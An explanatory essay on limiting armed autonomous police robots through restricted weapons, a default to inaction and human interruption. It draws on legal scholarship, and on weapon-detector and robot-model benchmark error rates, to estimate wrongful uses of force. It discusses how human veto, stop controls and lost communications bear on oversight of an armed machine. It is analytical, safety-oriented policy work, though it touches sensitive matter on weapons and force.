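# Limits on armed autonomous robots: restricted weapons, inaction by default and human interruption

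## How limits on an armed robot are meant to make up for its errors

An armed police robot is a ground or aerial machine that carries a weapon for use on people. American police already use ground robots to dispose of bombs and enter dangerous buildings, and *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms* (Sinclair, 2018) cites a count of at least 347 state and local police, fire and emergency units that had acquired drones by April 2017. When a person operates the robot, that person decides whether to use force, and ordinary policing law mostly covers the case. If the robot's own software makes that decision, it will sometimes misjudge when the law allows force. Three proposed limits are meant to make up for such errors. Designers would restrict what the robot may carry and do, make it hold back unless every condition for force is met, and let a human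 officer beside it interrupt.

Suppose an officer and a wheeled robot answer a domestic-violence call at night. The robot carries a Taser, and its software decides when to fire. In the kitchen, a man holding a dark, narrow phone stands over a woman sitting on the floor. The officer shouts at him to drop it, but he keeps hold of it and takes a step, perhaps towards the woman or the door. The robot's image classifier labels the phone a knife with moderate confidence.

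The inaction default applies first. The robot's designers have written down its force criteria, the conditions that must all hold before it may use force. These might be that the man has a weapon, that someone is within his reach, that he has heard an order and ignored it, and that nobody else is in the line of fire. If any criterion is unmet or uncertain, the robot uses no force. Here the classifier is only moderately confident that the object is a knife, so the robot holds back. The default would not have prevented the use of force if the classifier had been confident and wrong, because the software would have counted the criterion as met.

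The remaining safeguard is the human partner, the officer who works alongside the robot and can interrupt its use of force. From two metres away, she may see the lit screen and press a stop control. This puts the robot into its safe state, which its designers chose as the least harmful condition to stop in. But she has to notice in time and trust what she sees over the robot's reading. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which is known as automation bias.

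If she misses it too, the choice of weapon means the man gets an electric shock instead of a bullet, and he will very probably live. Some people have died after police used Tasers on them, so many writers call the Taser "less-lethal" rather than "non-lethal".

Shocking the man with the phone would be a wrong trigger, a decision to use force where nothing justified it. If he had been holding a knife, the robot's hesitation could have been a missed trigger, a failure to use force where someone needed it. The three limits change only how often the robot's performance shortfall leads to force, and how badly that force hurts. The shortfall is the gap between how well the robot judges and carries out force and the standard set by the law or a competent officer. It remains because the limits don't improve the robot's camera or classifier.

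### From weapons of war to police patrols

The idea that limits can make up for a robot's shortcomings comes from the law of war. Alan Schuller is a US Marine Corps lawyer and former artillery officer. His 2017 article, *At the Crossroads of Control*, sets out five principles for keeping autonomous weapons lawful. The fifth, as Sinclair quotes it, is that limitations on such a system "may compensate for performance shortfalls".

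The reasoning behind it is clearest in a later article, Schuller's *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* (2019). Schuller argues that the law forbids people to build a weapon with so much authority and capability that they cannot reasonably predict whether anyone could use it lawfully. By capabilities he means physical ones: the vehicle, its sensors, its weapons and how long it can stay in an area. Authorities are what the software may do, which can range from following fixed rules to using a neural network that keeps learning in the field. In Schuller's view, whether people can make that prediction depends on the exact combination of authorities and capabilities they give the weapon, not on either alone.

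If that is right, a designer with an unreliable system can improve its software, or reduce its authority or capability until the system as a whole is predictable enough. One of Schuller's hypothetical cases is an unmanned submarine that hunts enemy submarines. He thinks it could meet the legal standard, partly because its goals are easy to express in numbers and partly because the standard is easier to satisfy in the open sea than in a town, where the machine would need better judgement.

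Another of Schuller's principles is that a learning system may lawfully be unpredictable in some ways, as long as its unpredictability is reasonably unlikely to make its actions unlawful. A limit can therefore help even if the software remains just as erratic. A robot without a firearm may act unexpectedly as often as one with a firearm, but fewer of its unexpected actions will kill people.

Sinclair applied this argument to policing a year later. He thinks four of the five principles carry over fairly easily. He leaves out Schuller's view that the law of war requires no human involvement shortly before a lethal strike, because he would not let a fully autonomous police robot carry weapons meant to kill. His examples for the principle about limitations are a programmed bias towards inaction unless the robot strictly meets all criteria for force, a human partner's power to interrupt, and restrictions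 on the types of weapon. He writes that any of these can help to account for unpredictable responses and may move a potentially unreasonable use of force towards a reasonable one.

The passage is short and hedged. It contains no test data, such as a trial showing that a robot with an inaction bias wrongly shocks fewer people than one without, or a measurement of how often a partner stops a robot in time. Its one supporting footnote, attached to the clause on weapons, cites a law-review article on armed drones. Sinclair makes a legal argument about what would count in a robot's favour and does not try to measure the size of each effect.

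Sinclair also makes the generous assumption that a robot deciding by itself to use less-lethal force has sensors and software that let it make on-scene decisions at least as well as a human patrol officer. The limits are therefore meant to make up for the shortcomings that remain in an already capable machine, chiefly its unpredictability. Anyone who cites the same passage to defend a robot that is plainly worse than an officer is relying on the limits to make up for much more than Sinclair intended.

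In Schuller's terms, the choice of weapon reduces the robot's capability, while the inaction default and the power to interrupt reduce its authority. The default lowers the number of times the robot tries to use force, the human partner stops some of those attempts, and the choice of weapon limits how much harm the rest can do. Of these limits, only the default makes missed triggers more common when it works as intended. The partner can also cause them by stopping force that someone needed, but only by mistake.

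### Who makes the decision to use force

Sinclair sorts robots into three levels of autonomy, and the dividing point is who decides, in the moment, whether to use force. A person fully controls a remotely operated robot, steering it and using its tools with information from its sensors. A semi-autonomous robot shares its operation with a human controller but leaves the decision to use force to the human. His example is a small drone that a patrol officer launches from the boot of her car at a domestic-violence call. The drone keeps the best distance from her without anyone steering it, while a colleague at the station watches the video and decides whether to use anything on board.

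A fully autonomous robot decides for itself whether to use force. Sinclair defines this as a machine that reacts to its sensors, adjusts its reactions as the scene changes and acts without human input in time for the action to matter. He allows for degrees of autonomy within this definition, depending on whether the machine can learn from its surroundings and how far a person could still stop it after deployment.

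Those gradations matter for the human partner because "a human can intervene" can mean either consent, where the robot waits for a person's approval before acting, or veto, where it proceeds unless a person stops it. A robot that needs consent is semi-autonomous by the definition above, since the person makes the decision. A robot subject only to veto is fully autonomous, even if an officer is standing next to it with a finger on the stop control. Sinclair describes a partner who can "interrupt" the robot's use of force, which fits veto. In the kitchen, a robot subject only to veto fires the Taser while the officer is looking at the woman on the floor, whereas a robot that needs consent waits.

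His general rule is that autonomy and lethality should stand in an inverse relationship. The more the machine decides, the less deadly its means should be. That sounds like a sliding scale, but his recommendations have a single step in them. He treats remotely operated and semi-autonomous robots alike and would let both use force up to and including deadly force when they patrol with a human partner. The drop comes where the human stops making the decision. Past that point he would allow only weapons that are not meant to kill, such as Tasers and pepper spray, again with a partner present. (He would also hold the police agency strictly liable if a fully autonomous robot wrongly killed or seriously injured someone.)

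The step is in the right place if the main worry is what an unsupervised machine might do unexpectedly. But it means the scheme requires little of semi-autonomous robots. An operator who approves force because software has labelled an object "knife" formally makes the decision, and under Sinclair's rule the robot's weapon could be a gun.

### The legal test of reasonable force

In the United States, police use of force counts as a seizure of the person, and the Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable seizures. Force is unreasonable if a reasonable officer on the scene would not have used it, given all the circumstances. The limits on a robot are meant to keep its conduct within this standard.

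In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a case about a fleeing suspect, the Supreme Court weighed the nature and quality of the intrusion on the person against the government interests said to justify it. It held that police may use deadly force to stop a suspect only with probable cause (roughly, solid factual grounds) to believe that he poses a serious danger to officers or the public. Deadly force here means force that creates a substantial risk of death or serious bodily injury in the circumstances, however the weapon is labeled, so a Taser shock to a man on a roof edge could qualify.

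*Graham v. Connor* (1989) supplied the questions that courts put to any use of force. Sinclair takes them from a summary by the policing scholar Michael Palmiotto:

- How severe was the offence?
- Did the suspect pose an immediate threat to the officer or to others?
- Was the suspect actively resisting or trying to escape?

Courts answer these questions by considering the totality of the circumstances from the standpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, and they disregard the officer's motives. Ignoring motives makes the test easier to apply to a robot than one might expect, because nobody has to work out what the robot intended.

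The difficulty is establishing the facts. In the kitchen, the dispatcher's report largely settles how severe the offence is. The immediate threat depends on what the man is holding and which way he is stepping, but the robot has misread the object and cannot tell which way he is moving. Resistance depends on whether he heard and understood the order. The robot has to assess both threat and resistance through its own perception, so an error in perception directly affects the legal judgement.

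Courts also make an allowance for officers who have to decide in a split second, under tense and fast-changing conditions. It is debatable how much of that allowance a robot should get, since it feels no fear and computes quickly. Sinclair expects the reasonableness standard to be flexible enough that an AI need not be perfect, provided that its unpredictable responses are unlikely to be unlawful. Schuller, writing about war, sets a somewhat higher standard, ideally between human performance and perfection. He reports a widespread view that AI should not be held only to the low standards humans sometimes show. A robot falls further short of Schuller's standard than of an average officer's performance, so the limits have more to make up for.

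Each limit bears on the test in its own way. A shock is less intrusive than a bullet, so restricting the weapon reduces the intrusion that *Garner* weighs against the government's interests. The inaction default is meant to prevent the robot from using force unless the *Graham* factors are clearly present. The partner is an officer on the scene whose judgement can replace the software's. But a court would still look at the particular shock to the particular man, and a careful design would not by itself excuse it if no reasonable officer would have fired.

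Sinclair thinks constitutional law might allow autonomous robots to carry firearms. If the technology were far better, he concedes, a court applying *Garner* and its successors could find it reasonable for a machine to kill someone who posed an immediate threat to others, or a dangerous, positively identified suspect who had refused an order to stop. He considers that too permissive and proposes asking instead whether the benefit to society of letting autonomous devices use deadly force outweighs the risk. He would withhold such force until AI is mature enough and the public accepts it. He admits that this ban may be more a matter of policy than of law, because courts dislike sorting police force into deadly and non-deadly kinds.

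International human rights law is stricter. It starts from the right to life and allows police to use force only as a last resort (necessity) and only if the harm does not exceed what the threat or the lawful aim warrants (proportionality). Under the United Nations standards that Sinclair cites, police may use deadly force to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest or stop the escape of someone who poses that kind of danger. He adds that these rules have little practical effect in American courts, although many police departments there have similar policies.

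"Proportionality" has different meanings in the law of war and in policing. In the law of war, as Schuller explains, it means weighing unintended harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack, and a combatant is a lawful target even if a milder option exists. In policing, harm to the suspect himself counts. Autonomous weapons can fall under both bodies of law. RULAC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) introduces a study that applies the two together and covers the planning and aftermath of an attack as well as its conduct.

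A last-resort rule probably restricts a robot more than an officer. An officer facing a possible knife may not be able to wait safely. A robot can wait, back off, or roll between the man and the woman, risking minor damage. Because it has more options for longer, force becomes necessary later, if at all. This is a legal reason to make inaction the default, regardless of the robot's error rate.

A robot cannot plead self-defence, because that justification depends on danger to an officer's own life and a robot has no life to lose. Sinclair calls this the easy part of the analysis, and he says the same of a remote operator far from the scene. Losing this defence matters considerably in practice. Sinclair cites the law professor Elizabeth Joh, who observed that courts give considerable deference to officers who say they feared for their lives, and a robot's owner cannot claim that fear. Police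 may well arrest a man for damaging a robot's camera with a bat, but he has not created the threat to life that would justify deadly force.

The remaining grounds for force are the defence of other people and the rule on dangerous fleeing suspects, which Sinclair treats as a form of the same thing. A robot that patrols alone will often have nobody to defend. When it patrols with an officer, many attacks on the pair endanger her, and the robot may again use force in her defence. Its criteria for using force therefore have to distinguish threats to the officer, who can also stop the robot, from threats to the robot itself.

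### Robots and force up to 2026

In the best-known case of an American police robot killing someone, humans made the decision to use force. On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson killed five Dallas police officers and wounded nine other people, two of them civilians, in a 45-minute gun battle, then barricaded himself in a parking garage. Officers attached a pound of C4 explosive to a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot, drove it into the garage and detonated the explosive, killing him. Sinclair says a new age of lethal force in American policing began that night.

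But by his own categories, this was a remotely operated robot, and people made every decision that mattered. Seth Stoughton, a law professor quoted by Sinclair, said that once circumstances justify lethal force, the method of delivering it is probably not legally relevant. The killing shows that police will improvise a weapon from a robot under enough pressure. It offers no evidence about how well a robot judges when force is justified, and it involved neither an inaction default nor a veto.

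In the other uses of force that Sinclair describes, the robot also extends an officer's reach but leaves the judgement to the officer. Police have sent robots to toss tear gas or pepper spray into rooms before officers went in. In September 2016 sheriff's deputies in California used one to creep up behind an armed man and take his rifle while a helicopter and shouting officers distracted him. As early as 2007, the manufacturer iRobot announced that it would work with Taser International on a version of its PackBot that carried a Taser, a less-lethal weapon.

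Sinclair treated police robots that make their own force decisions as a matter for the near future. He expected police to keep humans in deadly-force decisions at least until the military took them out, and he noted that the US military had not publicly acknowledged doing so or intending to. His survey ends in 2018, so it cannot show whether any police robot has made its own force decision since then, and the Dallas case cannot show this either.

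The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) reports that militaries already use autonomous weapons against targets such as missiles, radars and warships. They generally use them where civilians are absent or excluded, and often under human supervision. These are limits in Schuller's sense, because they restrict the weapon's targets, location and freedom to act, so that it doesn't have to make most of the hard judgements about people. The ICRC also reports a trend towards loosening these limits.

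A police department can adopt only part of this practice. It can supervise a robot and restrict its actions, but it cannot confine the robot to places without civilians, because the people police deal with are civilians, including the man in the kitchen.

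## Estimating how often the robot would use force wrongly

How strict a robot's limits need to be depends on how many errors it would make without them. Suppose a human partner stops nine out of ten unjustified shocks. If the robot would otherwise shock 1,000 people a year without justification, 100 people are still shocked. If it would otherwise shock ten, one person is still shocked. A police department could defend one wrongful shock a year far more easily than 100.

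Error rates are easy to misread because few police encounters justify force. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot attends 100,000 encounters and 100 of them justify force. Its software triggers force in 99% of those 100, and wrongly triggers it in 1% of the other 99,900.

| | Encounters that justify force | Encounters that do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot uses force | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
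| Robot holds back | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The robot makes the right decision in 99% of encounters, yet 999 of its 1,098 triggers are wrong, which is 91%. In general, let *p* be the share of encounters that justify force, *s* the share of those in which the robot triggers, and *f* the share of the other encounters in which it wrongly triggers. The share of its triggers that are wrong is then

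*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*]

When *p* is this small, *f* matters much more than *s*. Raising *s* from 99% to 100% adds one right trigger but removes none of the 999 wrong ones. Cutting *f* to 0.1% reduces the wrong triggers to about 100, but that is still half of all triggers. If one encounter in ten justified force, however, the original software would produce 9,900 right triggers and 900 wrong ones, so only 8% would be wrong. The share of wrong triggers in one setting is therefore a poor guide to the share in another.

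A department could estimate *f* by sending the robot out unarmed and recording when its software would have used force. If the software never wrongly chose force in 3,000 unselected encounters that didn't justify it, the department could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%. Estimating *s* is much harder because, with these figures, the robot would have to attend about 100,000 encounters to meet 100 that justify force. Staged scenarios would provide cases faster, but people acting out a threat may not behave like people making a real one.

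### How a robot can get the decision wrong

The robot in the kitchen misperceived an object, and gun detectors that use ordinary security cameras make similar mistakes. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, describes a ZeroEyes system that mistook a student's clarinet for a firearm. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) describes a detector that mistook a student's book for a gun. Detectors also miss real guns when a hand, another person or a poor image obscures part of the weapon. The paper's remedy is to have the software consider the person's posture as well as the object, which corrected the error with the book. Posture can also mislead a detector. The Banner reports that investigators traced a false gun alert at a Baltimore County school in October 2025 to the position and angle of a student's hand.

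Software can also give a wrong answer a high confidence score. In *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, Colledanchise (2021) tested Google's image-recognition service on a paper printout of a fire extinguisher, and the service labelled it a fire extinguisher with a score of 94%.

Even a robot that detects everything correctly can use force wrongly. Colledanchise imagines people playing airsoft, a game with replica guns that fire plastic pellets, in an abandoned building. A bystander reports trespassers, and a police officer sends in a drone to look around before any officers enter. The drone sees a woman shoot at a man with a rifle and shocks her with a Taser.

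As far as anyone could tell from the picture, the drone has detected the rifle and the shot correctly, but it wrongly concludes that the man is in danger. A sharper camera might not help, because the evidence that this is a game lies elsewhere, perhaps in the players' masks, the man's lack of alarm or the original call, which was about trespassing. If the only criterion for using force were that someone was firing a gun at another person, it would count as met.

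Rules on police force depend heavily on reading people in this way. In *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, a draft paper on automating police force, Asaro (2016) argues that officers have to judge both a person's capacity and intention to do harm, using social expectations that would be hard to build into a machine. He also lists people who need special consideration in police encounters, including those who are deaf, mentally ill or in a medical emergency. If the man in the kitchen were deaf, the robot could mistake his silence for refusal. Surrender is hard to recognise for the same reason. A man who raises both hands while still holding a phone is surrendering, but software that has labelled the phone a knife may treat it as a raised weapon.

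A robot will also meet situations unlike its training data. According to Jacobs, ZeroEyes trained its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm, but no company can train on every harmless object that someone might carry. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) warns that existing methods often perform less well in real settings, and it lists low-quality footage, small guns, changing light and lookalike objects among the things that make detection difficult. A patrol robot could face all of these at once in a dark kitchen.

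Acting late can turn a right decision into a wrong one. If a man drops his knife just before the robot fires, the shock hits someone who has already complied. Slowness also causes missed triggers. In the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, a student fired ten shots within 17 seconds (Undark, *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026).

A robot that loses communications can still use its own sensors, but it cannot receive corrections. A dispatcher may learn that the caller described the wrong man, or the partner may press a wireless stop control from the next room, but neither message will reach the robot. A fully autonomous robot could keep acting without them. Tests on stored images cannot measure this risk, so a department would have to cut the link during trials and record what the robot did.

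### Measured error rates of weapon detectors

The weapon detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) found 90.2% of the weapons in 2,191 test images it had not been trained on, and 94.3% of its detections were correct. Those scores are good, but about 80% of the test images contained a weapon, and a police robot would rarely encounter weapons that often.

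If each of the 1,747 images with a weapon showed exactly one, the detector found roughly 1,576 weapons and made about 95 false detections. If those false detections were spread evenly over the whole set, about 4% of images would contain one. If the robot in the invented example judged each encounter from one image and treated every detection as grounds for force, it would trigger correctly about 90 times and wrongly more than 4,000 times. In live use, the system also applies a stricter confidence filter and waits for several frames to agree, which should remove some false detections, but a real encounter would also give it thousands of frames in which to make one.

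Developers can lower the detection threshold to find more weapons, but this also increases false alarms. In this test, nearly all detections were correct until the detector was finding about 90% of the weapons, after which the proportion fell. The invented robot catches 99% of the cases that justify force, so it would be operating in the range where a larger share of this detector's detections are wrong.

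Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Baltimore County's public schools, which use software from the company Omnilert to search their camera footage for guns. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), a Newsweek story produced with an AI assistant, reports figures from Maryland's inspector general for education. Omnilert's monitoring system filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags required a call.

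As Matthews points out, this does not mean the software misidentified a gun 99% of the time, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The distinction matters less for an armed robot. Staff have good reason to check a student carrying a replica, but a robot that shocked him merely for carrying it would still have used force wrongly.

Walk-through scanners use different sensors, but real threats are also rare among the people they screen. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that Evolv scanners in 27 Baltimore city high schools process 14,000 entries each morning and raise an alert on about 30% of them. Nearly all of these roughly 4,200 daily alerts are for things like laptops and drink containers. The school system said that the scanners had detected no weapons in the previous school year.

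That figure can't show how many weapons got through, because missed weapons tend to be discovered only after an attack. According to Undark, a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife through Evolv scanners in 2022 and, police say, later attacked a classmate with it. Omnilert's software was running at Antioch High School during the 2025 shooting but did not detect the gun, which was out of view of the cameras it monitored. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world.

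All these systems send an alert to a person. A robot that fired on the same evidence would have a harder decision to make, because it would also have to judge whether the armed person posed a threat that justified force.

### Error rates of robots that run on AI models

Developers increasingly build robots around large models trained on text and images. A vision-language model can describe a scene and answer questions about it. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The available safety tests mostly cover accidents and physical hazards, so they measure some of the abilities a police robot would need, but not its judgement about force.

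*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested models that were current in September 2025. In 319 written scenarios based on American hospital injury records, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic picked the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse at judging the effect of a proposed action, with a top score of 74%. Accuracy also fell by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 when the models watched videos instead of reading text.

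Another part of the test gave each model a physical rule and an image, and asked it to point to objects that satisfied the rule. For example, a model might be told that its robot could lift no more than 20 kg, then asked to point to objects it could safely pick up. The researchers counted a violation whenever the model pointed to a forbidden object. Across 164 pairs of rules and images, the violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. The models had been given the rule, so their difficulty was in applying it to the image. A similar model would have the same difficulty applying written criteria for the use of force.

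Jindal and colleagues also measured timing by showing the models 287 generated videos, each five to ten seconds long, and asking for the last moment when a humanoid robot could have prevented an injury. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos. A man holding a knife can drop it in half a second. The smaller, faster models that would suit a robot's onboard computer generally scored lower, so a designer may have to give up accuracy to get a quick response.

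Five people judged each video, and the researchers discarded videos on which the judges disagreed too much. That makes sense in a benchmark, which needs correct answers. But it may make these tests easier than police work in one respect, because people often disagree about whether police force was justified.

*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tested seven robot models on hazards involving hands, people, fire, electricity, water and falls, where the correct response was to stay still. It counted a response as unsafe if any of six movement values rose above a very low threshold at any point. The models' average failure rates ranged from 95.67% to 100%, and five of the seven failed every time. The results show that a model trained to carry out tasks won't necessarily stop by itself when it should, but they are not injury rates, because even a slight twitch counted as a failure.

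Safety training reduced the unsafe rate of another model, WoG, from 98.92% to 9.67% over three full evaluations. The remaining failure rate ranged from 0.5% in scenes with hands to 18% in scenes with a risk of falling, so a designer who looked only at the average could miss the situation in which a robot is least reliable. A robot that never moved would score perfectly on this test, so the designer would also need to measure how often the robot still acted when it should.

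A robot can make the right decision and still carry it out badly. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) contains examples of robots that complete their task but break a safety rule on the way. In one example, contact force spikes and falls again within a single control step. Someone who recorded only whether the robot completed its task would miss the spike. Similarly, a police robot might be right to restrain a man but injure him by gripping too hard.

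### Comparing the robot with an officer or with the law

Police officers make some of the same mistakes. Colledanchise cites a case in which Swedish police shot dead a disabled man carrying a toy gun, and another in which an officer fired at a man with autism, wrongly believing that the man was holding his therapist hostage. These cases show that people misread apparent threats, but not how often.

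Psychologists study officers' errors with simulations. A typical one shows a series of men holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone, and the officer has to press "shoot" or "don't shoot" within about a second. This gives the rates at which officers shoot unarmed men and fail to shoot armed ones, which look like the *f* and *s* of the worked example. But often half the men are armed, and the officer knows that nobody will get hurt. The task also treats a gun as sufficient reason to shoot, which would be wrong for the airsoft players.

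An officer's score on this task therefore can't be compared with the 94.3% and 9.67% above, which come from different tasks. A fair comparison would put officers and the robot through the same scenes, with the same information and the same proportion of real threats. It would also let officers do what they can do on patrol, such as step back, ask a question or wait.

If such a comparison existed, people could still disagree about what standard the robot has to meet. The average officer is the natural standard for deciding whether the robot would make things better or worse, and Sinclair's assumption that the robot is at least as capable as a patrol officer suggests using it. Asaro objects that judging a robot by existing police performance would set "a terrifying low bar". He also criticizes current American rules, which he considers weaker than international standards, and thinks a robot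 that followed them perfectly would be dangerous.

The average also doesn't show how errors spread. One officer's bad judgement affects the people she meets, but every robot with the same software may make the same mistake until someone fixes the software. For example, a fleet could match officers' overall error rate while repeatedly misreading deaf people.

The legal standard is better for reviewing a particular shock, because a good average doesn't help the person who was shocked. It allows for reasonable mistakes, so an officer who shot the airsoft player might have acted lawfully. It also doesn't specify how many errors are acceptable, which a designer needs to know when deciding how strict the limits should be.

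The choice of benchmark can greatly change that decision. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that officers attending the same 100,000 encounters would have used force wrongly 200 times. For the robot to match them, the limits would have to prevent about 800 of its 999 wrong triggers. Matching the officers would not excuse any of the remaining 200 or so under the legal standard.

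## Restricting the weapons, places and tasks

Restricting a robot's weapons limits the harm it can do even when its classifier fails completely and its partner isn't alert, because it can't fire a gun it isn't carrying. The robot in the invented example wrongly triggered force 999 times. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a gunshot kills one person in three and a Taser shock kills one in 1,000. The robot would then kill 333 people without justification if it carried a gun, and about one if it carried a Taser.

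The other 998 people would still get a painful shock for no good reason, because limiting the weapon only caps the harm from each wrong trigger. Limiting where the robot goes and which calls it attends can reduce the number of wrong triggers, because the robot meets fewer people it could misjudge.

Departments can also undo these limits, much as the Dallas police armed a robot built for bomb disposal. They can rewrite a policy quickly, but a designer can make the robot itself harder to arm, for instance by leaving out the mounts and firing circuits that a gun would need.

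### Sinclair's rules for patrols and weapons

Sinclair would restrict both what robots carry and how they patrol. He separates tactical robots, which work at street level, from operational ones, such as a high-flying drone that circles a city for hours.

| Robot | Force that Sinclair would allow |
|---|---|
| High-flying drone, whoever makes the decision | None |
| Tactical robot patrolling alone | None, because he would ban such patrols |
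| Remotely operated or semi-autonomous robot with a human partner | Up to deadly force |
| Fully autonomous robot with a human partner | Less-lethal weapons only |

He would let a department send out a robot by itself only for a specific job, such as examining a crime scene, and only with a human supervising on the spot. Apart from the risk of errors, he thinks people may find it hard to trust a robot, and community policing depends on trust between officers and residents. Federal guidance at the time required police drones to stay within sight of their operators, which fitted his rule, but he did not expect the guidance to last.

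The ban on force from high-flying drones is meant to keep police from copying the drone strikes of the war on terror. Sinclair bases it on the scholar Peter Kraska's list of signs of police militarization. One sign is a preference for surveillance and less-lethal technology over open violence, and a patrol robot with a Taser fits that description. So anyone who shares Kraska's concern has a reason to object to some of the robots Sinclair would allow.

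A low-flying drone can be just as deadly. Sinclair describes the Switchblade, a small exploding drone that flew in Afghanistan and fits in the boot of a car. His rules would bar police from using one that chose its own targets, but would apparently let an officer steer one into a suspect as long as the law allowed deadly force and the drone had a human partner on the scene.

Requiring a human to make that decision also doesn't guarantee a good one. A remote operator is in no danger, so she can take more time, which Sinclair thinks may make her more deliberate. But he also cites the legal writer Alexandra Breshears, who argues that distance makes people more likely to use force. The operator depends on a video feed that may lag, and she can only see and hear the scene. Sinclair suggests that courts could consider the feed's quality and delay when judging whether her decision was reasonable.

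His rule for autonomous robots bans weapons "designed and intended exclusively for the application of deadly force" but allows a wide range of others. He mentions two proposed drones, one that delivers an 80,000-volt shock and another whose four barrels can fire up to 80 pepper or solid plastic balls per second. The rule would allow both, although the second could injure a whole crowd if it were triggered wrongly just once. The rule classifies weapons by their purpose, but the cap on harm depends on what they do when the robot is wrong. A designer could also lower the cap by limiting the number of shots, for example by loading the robot with a single Taser cartridge.

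### Limits on place, time and target

Restricting the robot's tasks can remove more wrong triggers than a large improvement in its software. Suppose the department lets the robot carry its Taser on only 500 of the 100,000 calls, those that dispatchers flagged because someone reported a weapon, and these include 50 of the 100 encounters that justify force. If the robot still triggers wrongly on 1% of the other 450 calls, it will do so four or five times instead of 999.

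The error rate would probably be higher on those calls, because more people would be shouting, moving suddenly or holding something. Even at 10%, there would be only 45 wrong triggers. But the robot couldn't use force in the 50 justified cases outside the flagged calls, so human officers would have to deal with them as they do now. The limit also depends on what callers report. If a caller describes a phone as a knife, the robot goes into an encounter where it is likely to make the same mistake.

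Limits on area and time make it easier to predict whom a robot might harm. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where. An officer who arms a robot for ten minutes in one flat has a much better idea of whom it might shock than if she let it patrol a district all night, when it could shock someone she has never seen. Its permission to use force would also expire after the ten minutes unless she renewed it, which gives partial protection if the robot loses contact with her.

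Wartime limits on targets are harder to apply elsewhere. The ICRC describes militaries that can restrict an autonomous weapon to targeting missiles or radars. It wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, makes similar demands.

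If police adopted the ban on targeting people, an autonomous robot could perhaps disable a drone over a crowd or puncture the tyres of an empty car. It could not shock the man in the kitchen, whether he was holding a phone or a knife. The ban would apply however mild the weapon, so it would rule out the autonomous Taser robot that Sinclair accepts.

Governments have not agreed on any such rule even for war. They discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Nearly 100 countries had pushed for a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and any country can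 block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) describes the final text as a watered-down compromise.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said afterwards that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. The convention deals with armed conflict, so even a strong agreement in 2028 would probably leave robots used in ordinary policing to national law.

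### How badly less-lethal weapons injure people

A designer can't tell how low the cap is without knowing how often a weapon kills or permanently injures the people it hits. The available figures for Tasers don't quite measure this. The National Institute of Justice (2011), the US Justice Department's research agency, reported that between 17% and 64% of civilians were injured when police used force, depending on the department. Most injuries were bruises, strains and abrasions. Tasers and pepper spray could reduce suspects' injuries significantly, although the results differed between departments.

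Deaths are rarer and harder to interpret. *Lethal in Disguise 2*, a report on crowd-control weapons by Physicians for Human Rights and a network of civil liberties groups, links Tasers and similar devices to more than 100 deaths in custody in the United States. It lists the devices as contributing factors, not necessarily the only cause. The count also comes without the total number of shocks, which is needed to calculate the risk of death. A hundred deaths would be one in 1,000 if there were 100,000 shocks, but one in 10,000 if there were a million.

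Researchers have collected more data on impact projectiles, such as rubber bullets and beanbag rounds. *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 26 studies covering 1,984 injured people. Of these, 53 died and 300 were permanently disabled. Among the survivors, 71% of injuries were severe, meaning they needed professional medical care.

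That is a death rate of about 3% among people whose injuries reached a medical study. People who were only bruised mostly aren't in the data, so the rate per shot must be lower. Some of the studies also selected the worst cases. One covered 17 people who had all died, and another covered 154 who were all permanently disabled. Excluding the first study lowers the death rate to 1.8%, and excluding the second lowers the disability rate from 15% to 8%.

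Most of the people in the review were outside the United States, and many were hit by ammunition that an American police robot would be unlikely to carry. Bullets with a metal core or other metal parts caused 237 of the 300 disabilities. The three American studies covered 242 injured people, four of whom died and three of whom were permanently disabled. These numbers are small, but the ammunition in the American studies is probably the closest match to what an American police department would use.

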